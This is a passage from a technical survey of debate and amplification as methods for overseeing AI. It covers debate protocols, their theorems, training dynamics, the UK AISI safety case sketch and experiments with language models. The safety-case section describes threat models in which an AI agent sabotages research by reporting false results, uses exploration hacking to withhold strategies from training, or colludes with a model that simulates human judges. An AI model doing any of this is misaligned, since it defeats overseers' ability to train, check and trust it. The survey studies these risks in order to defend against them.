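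This goal rules out part of the 2018 result. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters who can do only polynomial work can't help the judge decide problems much beyond NP. Their debates can still save human effort, since a plan might require a million human judgments while the debate about it requires only one.

### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debaters have limited time and the judge needs far less than they do. A dishonest debater may still have unlimited power. In the simplest version, everyone agrees on a plan M that includes questions to the human H, and the debate goes like this:

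1. Alice writes out every step of M, with the answer she expects H to give to each question.
2. Bob either accepts the result or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, and asks H if the step is a question to H.

The written-out tree of subtotals for the 1,024 numbers is a debate of this kind. Under the theorem, if M takes T steps, an honest debater can win with roughly T log T steps, and the judge asks H a constant number of questions, however large T is.

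If Alice's result is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it without any insight by repeating her steps one by one. She can't use an obfuscated argument, where the flaw sits in a part nobody has time to expand, because she has already expanded everything.

A second version allows for people who don't always give the same answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, but identifying those flaws takes judgment. Alice states the probability that a person would call a particular study flawed, say 75%. The debaters then draw the answer at random with that probability, using random numbers from both sides so that neither can rig the draw. If Bob disputes the 75%, the judge asks many people and compares the share who call the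 study flawed with Alice's figure.

Bob can win this way only if Alice's error is large enough for the judge to notice, so many small errors might go unnoticed and add up. The theorem therefore depends on a number K such that if each of H's probabilities changes by at most δ, the chance that M answers yes changes by at most Kδ.

Suppose M approves a contract only if a person approves each of its 1,000 clauses. The contract always passes if people are certain to approve every clause, but it passes only 37% of the time if they approve each clause with probability 0.999, so K is at least 632. The number of questions for people grows with K², which is about 400,000 here, so debate doesn't reduce the number of questions below the 1,000 needed to check every clause directly. If M instead takes a majority vote over 1,000 judgments, each a yes with probability two-thirds, K stays below 6.

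The published rules have the judge collect 192 × (150K)² × log 100 answers to the disputed question, which is about 20 million even for K = 1. Nobody could follow these rules with real people. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for small constants, so a closer analysis might reduce the number a lot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, with slightly different rules and constants.

### What the honest debater must already be able to do

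In doubly-efficient debate, an honest Alice must write out all of an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. A system with Ramanujan's intuition but no proof could not do this.

She also has to predict how people would answer every question in the argument. When answers vary and K = 1, her probabilities must be accurate to about one part in 600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that models learn to predict human judgment from their training data and from practice debates, so only the judge's questions take up human time. They suspect this may overestimate the models, and leave open whether rough predictions would be enough.

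*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates the burden with the example of an AI programmer, who would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism a reviewer might raise. In the original form of debate, the programmer would only have to explain the part that the reviewer attacks.

The debates also have to continue after training, whereas in the 2018 proposal developers needed them only for training. When someone uses the system, Bob still examines Alice's output, and the user trusts it only if Bob finds no fault.

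### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, again lets Alice expand a single branch of her argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob states the probability that it is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
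4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim until, after *d* rounds, it is small enough for H to judge.

Alice scores when Bob's numbers are wrong in the direction she predicted. Let *p* be Bob's probability for the current claim. After he gives probabilities for its subclaims, the judge uses them to draw a random combination of answers and works out whether the claim would hold (*v* = 1) or not (*v* = 0). Alice receives *v* − *p* if she said that *p* was too low, and *p* − *v* if she said it was too high. In the last round, H's answer replaces *v*. The stakes rise each round, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

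Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She and Bob, the other debater, both know from the quick Miller–Rabin test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into four ranges and claims that none contains a factor. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to pick the range that does, and he could only guess.

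Under the new rules, Bob says that exactly one of the four subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 75% chance of being true. The main claim is then certainly false, which agrees with his opening estimate. Alice has to say which of his 75% estimates is wrong and in which direction, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range at random and says 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise, for an average gain of zero. Further splits don't help her, so Bob wins when neither debater can locate the flaw.

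### Stable arguments and independent evidence

An honest Alice can also lose under these rules. Suppose she correctly claims that all ten steps of a proof are valid. A dishonest Bob answers that exactly one step is wrong, with a probability of 10% for each. He is completely wrong about the proof but only ten percentage points off on any single step. If Alice splits a step into ten smaller ones, he can be one point off on each of those. By the time H gives an answer, the penalty for his error is almost zero, so the rules provide no way to tell her sound proof from an obfuscated false one.

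Alice can avoid this with an argument that is less sensitive to errors in its parts. A split is ρ-*stable* if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

Suppose three laboratories test whether a batch of steel is strong enough, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The table shows how often a verdict of "strong enough" would be wrong under two rules.

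| Rule | Independent errors | Worst correlation | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two tests must be right | 2.8% | 15% | 1.5 |
| All three tests must be right | 27.1% | 30% | 3 |

The first rule does worst when laboratories always make mistakes in pairs, perhaps because they share equipment. Even then, cheating is harder for a dishonest Bob, because to make the verdict certainly wrong when all three tests are right, he has to be off by at least 67 points on one of them. He can't escape the penalty, since his errors can shrink by at most a factor of ρ per round and the stakes grow by the same factor.

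The main theorem has two parts:

- **An honest Alice can earn a minimum reward.** If she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her splits are ρ-stable, she gets at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average against any Bob.
- **Lying doesn't pay on average.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who does only moderately more work than she does and holds her average reward to that minimum times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

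Alice therefore answers nearly all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds the best reply. The second part of the theorem doesn't need stability, so even if Alice's argument is unstable, she can't expect to gain from a false claim, though she may lose with a true one.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the 2025 version of the theorem and corrected it in the July 2026 revision. The original definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained this definition with an argument whose subclaims are each 90% likely and whose conclusion is 95% likely. The three steel tests fit that description if their errors are independent, but not if the errors come in pairs.

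Brown-Cohen and Irving also reported a proof that, under the original definition, stable arguments exist whenever the questions at the bottom have enough independent evidence. The construction combines the evidence by repeated majority votes. They left open how often people can find such evidence, and whether a judge could tell that it is independent. For example, three studies that use the same faulty data set might look like three separate reasons to believe something.

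Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the formal work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious the problem is. She thought the hard part had always been accepting the honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. She would like a protocol that also accepts unstable arguments when the debaters could quickly tell which part was false. One example is a proof that the Miller–Rabin test works. The proof fails if any step fails, but a debater who knows the mathematics can check each lemma. Irving agreed with her.

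### A strategy that exists but that nobody can compute

The theorem says that a suitable Bob exists, but the method that finds him is impractical. It starts by giving equal probability to every combination of answers. It then looks for a test, built from Alice's own moves, that can tell Bob's probabilities from the true answers by more than a margin δ on average. If there is one, it adjusts the probabilities and looks again. With *q* subclaims per split, it stops after at most

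9 × 2^*q* / δ²

adjustments. For δ = 0.05, that is 28,800 adjustments with three subclaims and about 3.8 billion with twenty, which is why Alice may only split a claim into a few parts.

The finished Bob is fairly small, since he only applies the stored adjustments. But computing each adjustment requires the correct answers to the subclaims, which in general take exponential computing power to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* states that the algorithm "cannot be run". The proof therefore shows that a model of moderate size could play Bob's part well, but leaves open whether ordinary training would produce that model.

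Bob also needs to know whatever Alice knows. A commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that they assume two similar models with the same heuristics, and that the guarantee would fail if Alice were a much stronger model.

Finally, Bob can no longer make his own arguments. In the 2018 debate about a vacation, he could answer the objection to Bali by pointing out that an expedited passport takes two weeks. In prover-estimator debate, he can only assign a low probability to Alice's claim that the passport won't arrive in time. If the best reason to reject a claim is a fact that Alice never mentions, the judge may never hear it.

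### Measuring how fragile an argument is

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published simpler rules for the same kind of stable argument:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Her answers have to support the claim under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
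3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and they continue with that one.
4. After *d* rounds, H judges the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support a certain method, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her entries are false. Bob then has at least a 17/66 (about 26%) chance of finding a false entry by picking one at random. But if Alice lists only 50 papers, her claim could be wrong because of a single false entry, and Bob's chance may be as low as 2%. With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice loses at once if she relies on such a narrow majority.

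To calculate the sensitivity in general, call a set of subclaims *critical* if reversing all of its answers would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

*s* = min Σ *tᵢ*.

Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/*s*. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong form a critical set, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/*s*. Query complexity theorists call *s* the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the split is ρ-stable.

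In the example of the papers, each of the 66 entries gets a weight of 1/17, so *s* is about 3.9. Suppose the conclusion also requires a certain data set to be genuine. That claim gets a weight of 1 because an error there is enough to overturn the conclusion, and *s* rises to 4.9. Bob then checks the data set about 20% of the time. If he chose among the 67 subclaims with equal probability, he would check it only 1.5% of the time.

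These weights are an advantage over the single-prover method of Chen and colleagues, which uses uniform spot checks. Alice can also choose her splits during the debate, while their method needs a complete description of the computation at the start.

Over *d* rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is about one debate in a thousand. If Alice's claim is true and she has a suitable argument, she never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject it. About 4,700 debates, each with one question to H, would catch a false claim with 99% probability. By comparison, a tree with 99 subclaims per split and five levels ends in about 9.5 billion questions.

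### Honesty as a dominant strategy

In prover-estimator debate, the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's strategy, sometimes in complicated ways. In the new protocol, Bob only has to understand how the parts of the argument fit together. He calculates the same weights whatever Alice's strategy is, and doesn't need to know which of her answers are wrong.

Li and colleagues show that honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning that each does best by playing honestly, whatever the other does. This restores the stronger kind of equilibrium from earlier debate proofs, and they expect it to make training more stable. The guarantee also holds for each question separately. Prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over a distribution of questions, so an Alice who lies about one rare but important question could escape notice.

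The protocol still requires an honest Alice to know the answer to every subclaim, and to have an argument with low sensitivity. Adding up the list of 1,024 numbers fails the second requirement. A total is right if both of its subtotals are right, so each split has a sensitivity of 2. After ten rounds, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false total. He would need about 2,360 debates to catch one with 90% probability, which is more work for people than adding up the list. In the original debate, a Bob who did the additions himself could catch a false total every time.

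*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. This would work for the list of numbers. It is less clear what to do about a contract with one ruinous clause, which is sensitive but has no formal proof.

### What the optimality result means

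Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better under their assumptions. Take a tree with *d* levels in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two questions at the bottom are the same. A checker who wants to give the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ^*d*

answers from H. This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree from the beginning. They call their protocol *instance-optimal* because the limit applies to each individual argument of this kind, and not just to a few especially difficult ones.

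For the list of numbers, a checker who is right 99% of the time needs at least 0.98 × 1,024, or about 1,004, look-ups. This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge looks up a single number, because the checker in the theorem is Bob and the judge together. The count therefore includes every human answer that Bob knows or predicts for himself, and in doubly-efficient debate he has to predict all of them. The theorem sets a minimum on how much the two of them must find out between them, not on how many questions people must answer.

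The result also treats H as a black box, a restriction that also rules out single-prover methods such as the proof of IP = PSPACE. A protocol that used some other knowledge about human judgment might do better. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but hope a milder change to the assumption might be enough.

### Why the judge's reading is a separate question

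The fourth result leaves the debaters unlimited and reduces only the judge's work. In their February 2026 study of how much a judge has to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits with which a judge can always reach the right verdict under optimal play. They prove that

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}.

The left side contains every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The suffix "/poly" means the judge may also use notes of polynomial length that depend only on the size of the input. The right side contains the problems for which the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input size *n*.

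One half of the proof uses the trick in which Alice writes out the judge's own work and Bob points to an error. The other half concerns a judge who reads, say, 3 log₂ *n* bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read. Whatever the debaters write, there are fewer than *n*³ positions this judge could look at. The debaters can leave out the rounds the judge could never look at, and a table of polynomial length can list all of the judge's possible moves. The result is an ordinary debate of polynomial length, so this judge can't decide anything that such debates couldn't already decide.

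Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a judge would need around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, which is close to the lower limit of log₂ *n*. Their general upper bound also depends on how much work the original judge would have done, and is 63 bits if that work takes a circuit with *n*³ gates. Letting the judge choose positions at random saves at most a few bits.

None of this makes the debate easier for Alice and Bob, however little the judge reads. Suppose they disagree about a program that runs for 2³⁰⁰ steps. Alice has to know what happens in the first 2²⁹⁹ steps to write down the program's true state at the halfway point, and Bob has to know which half of a false record contains the error. Alice also has more to write, because she adds a record of the judge's work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether logarithmic reading is still possible when the debaters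 have limited computing power.

The table compares the four results with the unbounded proof, in which perfect debaters settle any problem in PSPACE along a single path through the debate tree.

| Result | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | An honest debater can win against an opponent with unlimited power, with few questions to people if K is small | Problems without an argument that Alice can write out in full |
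| Prover-estimator debate | Alice expands only one branch of her argument | Unstable arguments, counterarguments, and a guarantee for each individual question |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | One branch per debate, and honesty as the best strategy on every question | Sensitive arguments, and a reliable verdict from a single debate |
| Debate query complexity | All of PSPACE, with very little reading for the judge | Any limit on the debaters' work |

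## From a correct game to a trained model

In the debate about the total of 1,024 numbers, Bob can defeat every false claim by doing the additions himself, but at the start of training he hasn't learned to do this. Suppose Alice has learned to put her error in the second half of the list, and Bob has only attacked the first half. He loses every debate about a false total, even though a winning reply exists, because training can strengthen a move only after he has tried it. A developer with a correct game therefore still needs a reason to expect that training will find the game's winning strategies.

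### Amplification and distillation

Amplification and distillation is the training counterpart of HCH. A human H answers questions with help from copies of a model X, and X learns to give the same answers without help. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the idea on small algorithmic tasks. The loop has three steps:

1. H receives a question, asks X a few subquestions, and combines the replies into an answer.
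2. X trains to predict this answer from the question alone.
3. The improved X answers the subquestions in the next round.

X's replies start out random, so at first H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns those answers, H uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those too. For the list of numbers, X would first learn to report single positions, then totals of two positions, then of four, and after ten doublings the total of the whole list. Nobody has to run the whole tree, because each round adds only one level. X also doesn't have to follow the tree's steps, and may learn shortcuts that handle a whole problem at once.

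DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go through a similar loop, which *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) compares to amplification. The program's neural network guided a search through possible moves and was then trained to pick the moves the search favored. Unlike Go, amplification has no final score, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines replies.

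In one of the five tasks from 2018, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after, say, 40 applications of the rule. H asks X where 20 applications lead, then where 20 more lead from there. To save H's time, a second model learned to imitate H's part and produced the training data for X.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Training used H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. H was needed far less often because learning to split a question is easier than learning to answer it.

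But H was a short computer program that always split the questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues noted that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems. The developer must also choose training questions that include every subquestion H might ask. For example, if X never trains on totals of 256 numbers, it can't help with totals of 512.

### How errors build up over rounds

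X was always a little less accurate than the combination of H and X that it imitated. Accuracy also fell from one level to the next, because a correct answer at one level depends on several correct answers from the level below.

Small losses like these add up quickly. Suppose H adds perfectly, but each time X learns a new level, it gets 0.1% of the answers wrong at random. If *s* is the share of correct answers at one level, the share at the next is 0.999*s*². After ten doublings it is

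0.999²⁰⁴⁷ ≈ 0.13,

the same as for a full tree of people who fail at 0.1% of the steps.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a condition that prevents this when a weak model makes many attempts at each step of a long argument. If the argument has *L* steps and each fails with probability at most δ/*L*, the whole argument succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the steps depend on one another. Under this condition, a 90% chance of getting 2,047 steps right requires an error rate below 0.005% per step. Repeated attempts can bring the rate that low, but only if the model sometimes proposes a good step and something else can recognize good steps better than chance.

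A majority vote between rounds of training could also keep errors down. If a round doubles an error rate *e*, a vote among three independent answers reduces it to about 3(2*e*)² = 12*e*², which is less than *e* when *e* is below about 8%. An error rate of 1% would rise to 2% and then fall to 0.12%. But a vote can't correct mistakes that all copies of X share, so they enter the training data for the next level.

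In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano listed this kind of problem among the obstacles that might defeat his approach. He thought amplification might magnify some errors that are hard to control. He also worried that some important kinds of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person but also impossible to split up safely. A commenter on his AlphaGo Zero post considered safe distillation the hardest part of the scheme.

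The same difficulty arises when each overseer supervises a slightly stronger system, which then becomes the next overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calculates how often such a chain would succeed with the best number of links. In its numerical examples, the chance of success is below 52% when the last system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and lower for larger gaps. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage scores about 91% of the available points.

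### Debaters who don't know the judge

Debate has its own learning problem. The proofs usually assume that both debaters know how the judge decides, but a model in training has to find this out from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study this as a problem in online learning, where questions arrive one at a time and theorists count the learner's mistakes. Each round goes as follows:

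1. A yes-or-no question arrives, and Alice predicts the answer.
2. Alice and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments.
3. The judge announces which answer the exchange supports.

The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. With any of these judges, Alice can guarantee a verdict for the correct answer if she finds the right arguments, and she can never guarantee one for the wrong answer. The debaters see every verdict, but nobody tells them the correct answer. A mistake is a wrong prediction by Alice, even if she wins the debate.

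In a small example, the same question comes up in every round and Alice can use one of two arguments, one sound and one weak. If she uses the sound argument, the judge announces the correct answer whatever Bob says, and if she uses the weak one, the judge follows Bob. Alice knows neither the answer nor which argument is sound, so she picks an answer and an argument at random and changes them only when she loses. With probability 1/4, she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob agrees with her, she wins, changes nothing, and makes a mistake in every round.

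It seems obvious that Bob should have contradicted her. But a common objective for him is to minimize the number of rounds he loses in the worst case, and in the worst case Alice uses the sound argument and he loses every round. By this measure, all his strategies are equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose minimizing regret instead, which counts only the lost rounds that he could have won. Bob then has to contradict Alice every time, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

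### When cooperation works better

Regret doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the judge always announces the correct answer to one special question, whatever the debaters argue. There are also endless ordinary questions whose correct answer is no. For each ordinary question, Alice can defend her answer only if she picks the right one of two arguments, and she can't tell which is right.

In the worst case, she gets a new ordinary question every time and loses half the debates, so no strategy can guarantee her a regret below *T*/2 over *T* rounds. An Alice who guesses at random whenever she gets the special question also meets this standard. If that question comes up 1,000 times in a row, she makes about 500 mistakes, even though the judge told her the answer in the first round. Debaters who cooperate to avoid mistakes make at most one mistake.

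Lechner and colleagues describe this as a case where opposed debaters fail to learn. The result is a bit weaker, because an Alice who remembered the first verdict would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake. Opposed debaters can therefore learn here, but the objective doesn't require them to.

Lechner and colleagues also assume that cooperating debaters argue in good faith, but that is much of what debate training is supposed to achieve, and a developer can't easily ensure it. Nobody records the correct answers, so the developer can't reward the debaters for making few mistakes. Rewarding them for winning the judge's agreement might teach them to choose whatever arguments he accepts most easily.

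The paper calculates the best possible performance for cooperating debaters. An adversary chooses the questions and verdicts to cause as many mistakes as possible, but there must be at least one possible judge who would have given all those verdicts. The *debate learning dimension*, *d*, is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best debaters who don't choose at random. If *d* is finite, some strategy never makes more than *d* mistakes, and no strategy can guarantee fewer. If *d* is infinite, no strategy can guarantee a finite limit.

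In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction. Here, the debaters don't know which of their earlier predictions were wrong, so they must keep a separate count of mistakes for every rule that might still give the correct answers. The best strategy also considers every possible future exchange. So a small *d* means the debaters can keep their mistakes few, but not that practical training can find the strategy.

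### The cost of a few wrong verdicts

The results so far assume that the judge always applies his own rule correctly. Lechner and colleagues prove that if he misjudges up to *k* rounds, the learner's mistakes can grow in proportion to *kd*, where *d* is the bound on its mistakes when the judge makes no errors. In ordinary online learning, a learner with the same *d* makes only about *k* mistakes, plus smaller terms of order √(*kd*) + *d*.

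Suppose *d* = 10 and *k* = 100, and there is one question with a list of 40 possible arguments. If the answer is no, the judge always says no. If the answer is yes, the judge says yes only when a debater uses one particular argument, and the debaters don't know which one.

With a reliable judge, Alice and Bob can test two arguments per round and finish in 20 rounds. If Alice alternates between predicting yes and no, she makes ten mistakes, whichever answer is right. Now suppose the judge wrongly says no the first 100 times he hears the decisive argument. To rule out an argument, the debaters must try it 101 times, so they need

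40 × 101 / 2 = 2,020 rounds.

Until then, both answers remain possible, and each prediction Alice makes is wrong for one of them. She therefore makes at least 1,010 mistakes for one of the answers. For ordinary online learning, the formula gives about 142 mistakes if its omitted constant is 1.

The average can be lower than this worst case. If yes and no are equally likely and Alice predicts no until she hears a yes, she makes about 530 mistakes on average. The published lower bound on the average, *kd* − 1/4 or almost 1,000, is too high because its proof doesn't account for a long series of noes being evidence for no. Correcting this roughly halves the bound but leaves it proportional to *kd*. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average for any set of judges.

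In this example, a judge who is wrong in only 5% of rounds could prevent the debaters from ever learning which argument is decisive. If they try the arguments equally often, each comes up in 5% of rounds, and the judge can be wrong every time he hears the decisive one.

Errors at random times can do similar damage. In another example, every question is new, and three of the four combinations of arguments lead to the correct verdict. Debaters who argue at random and predict the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, whatever the debaters argue, a verdict is correct with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 and gives no information about the correct answer. Over 3,000 rounds, these roughly 1,000 errors lead the debaters to make about 1,500 mistakes.

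These examples probably exaggerate the danger for language models, because the debaters in them can't use the judge's reaction to one argument to predict the reaction to another. A trained model can usually generalize from similar arguments. Still, a developer can't assume that a judge who is wrong 5% of the time will produce a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

### Learned knowledge or computing power

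Lechner and colleagues also question the usual picture of superhuman AI as a machine that solves problems in PSPACE. They appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical device. Most researchers believe that even quantum computers can't efficiently solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP. If both claims are right, no AI system will solve these cases efficiently, let alone the worst cases of PSPACE-hard problems.

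Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It seems to solve an NP-hard problem, but they think it has probably learned regularities in the proteins that occur in nature. They likewise expect an AI system's advantage over people to come mostly from facts it has learned about the world.

This is a good reason to study how debaters learn, though speed alone can still give a system a large advantage on problems in P. Learned knowledge also creates a separate problem for debate, because a system like Ramanujan may have no argument a judge could follow.

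### A safety case as a chain of claims

UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch sets out what else a developer would need to show. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Here the system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data center without outside connections. After perhaps 12 hours, it sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center.

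The argument has four main claims, and the game's correctness supports only parts of two of them:

| Claim | What a proof about the game can support | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. | Efficient models exist that could play the equilibrium strategies. | Evidence that training finds them and that the models explore enough |
| At that equilibrium, the agent makes few mistakes. | The debate gives nearly the same answers as the full procedure M. | Good human input, and an M that finds the truth and isn't sensitive to small changes |
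| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use. | Nothing directly | Continued training on the agent's current work |
| The remaining mistakes can't cause a disaster. | Nothing directly | Limits on what the agent can do, and isolation between runs |

At a global equilibrium, neither model could do much better by switching to any other strategy. Developers can more easily observe a local equilibrium, where small changes in strategy no longer help. UK AISI admits that the evidence for getting from a local equilibrium to a global one is weak. Efficient methods exist for games whose strategies fit in a table, but debate is far too large to fit in one.

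Training can miss a winning counterargument by chance. If Bob tries it once in a million debates, there is a 90% chance that it never comes up in 100,000 debates. A model might also avoid a strategy on purpose so that training can't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

UK AISI suggests several checks, such as training Bob further while Alice's strategy stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Another check is to sample many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the agent should have been able to find. Nobody yet knows how to turn such checks into a reliable guarantee, and UK AISI strongly expects developers will also need new methods that look inside the models.

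### Human input and continued training

The claim that the agent makes few mistakes depends on people's judgments being mostly free of systematic errors. People can't judge every debate, so the developer also needs a model that accurately simulates their judgments. That model could misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Researchers can check human judgments against known answers in mathematics, but this may tell them little about how well people judge research plans.

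UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training and worries mainly about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues' results add to this worry, because a few errors in the wrong places might cause many more. UK AISI lists the acceptable amount of systematic error as an open question.

Even a well-trained agent may behave differently in use, because it meets unfamiliar problems or because it was only pretending to be honest. UK AISI therefore plans to submit every answer and action to debate and to keep training the agent at regular intervals. A separate version of the model also checks the final paper through several debates, and the developers use the paper only if it passes them all.

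The last claim depends on how many bad actions a successful sabotage requires. Suppose sabotage requires ten in one run, the agent performs 1,000 actions per run, and its error rate is 0.1%. The agent averages one bad action per run, and if the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs could take 100 bad actions in the hundredth and have the same average error rate. Continued training limits this only if the debates catch some of those bad actions in time.

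UK AISI wrote the sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind. Li and colleagues' protocol would fit this part of the argument better, because its guarantee holds for each question rather than only on average. UK AISI concludes that the argument as a whole isn't strong with current techniques.

### What theory tells a developer to build

Idealized analysis has still shaped how researchers design these schemes:

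| Design choice | Reason from the ideal version |
|---|---|
| Opposed debaters | An opponent can point to the one false step that the judge would otherwise miss. |
| Recursion on a disputed claim | With optimal play, one path gives the same verdict as the whole debate tree. |
| Statements before attacks | Alice can't move her error after Bob has chosen what to attack. |
| Questions to earlier copies | A copy can't adapt its answer to an attack it doesn't know about. |
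| One level of splitting per training round | If training succeeds completely, the model satisfies the definition of HCH. |
| Limits on an argument's sensitivity | A false conclusion can't depend on one hidden error among thousands of steps. |

Theory wasn't the only source of these rules, since disputed claims and cross-examination also came out of the physics debates between people.

The choice of opposed debaters has the most support, but Lechner and colleagues show that it doesn't determine the training objective. One developer could train opposed debaters to minimize worst-case losses, and another could train them to minimize regret. In the example with the sound and weak arguments, only the second developer could count on Bob to contradict a false answer.

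One of many other open choices is whether debaters pick their own answers, as in the original proposal, or developers assign them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, describes earlier training that assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time. This ensures that honest debaters practice against false claims, but it also rewards models for defending those claims. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) describes the alternative, open debate, in which the debater chooses its side. The proofs don't show which method teaches a model to be honest with less training.

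The proofs about debate assume that both debaters play perfectly, which suggests training the critic as well as the model it criticizes. But they don't show how to divide the training between the two, or what to do if one improves much faster. In amplification, developers have to decide whether the model should imitate the answers a human gives with its help, as in the 2018 experiments, or earn rewards based on those answers. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to need rewards.

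A developer must also decide whether to use one judge or several, and whether to ask for a simple verdict or a score. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Voudouris and colleagues in which systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce that risk. Researchers have done few experiments with such juries. The original PSPACE proof doesn't help a developer choose among these options, because it assumes a single judge who never makes a mistake.

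## Experiments with language models

Language models are much cheaper to study than people. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments from models, about 150 times as many as from people. With models in every role, researchers can test three predictions drawn from the ideal procedures:

1. As debaters get better, honest arguments gain more than dishonest ones, so the judge's verdicts become more accurate.
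2. A weak judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately with a debate than without one.
3. Training on those labels makes a model better at its task without teaching it to fool the judge.

### Whether skill favors the honest side

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate a text that the judge couldn't read. The judge's verdicts were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tried tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics and coding, where debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

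In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out a flaw in an earlier experiment of this kind. Its AI judge believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look especially bad. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Michael therefore trained a calibrated judge, one whose confidence matches how often it is right. They also trained a model to debate copies of itself about short stories, which the judge saw only through quotations that the debaters chose. They measured a debater's skill by its win rate against versions from other stages of training. As this skill increased, the judge's accuracy rose significantly in debates but not in consultancy.

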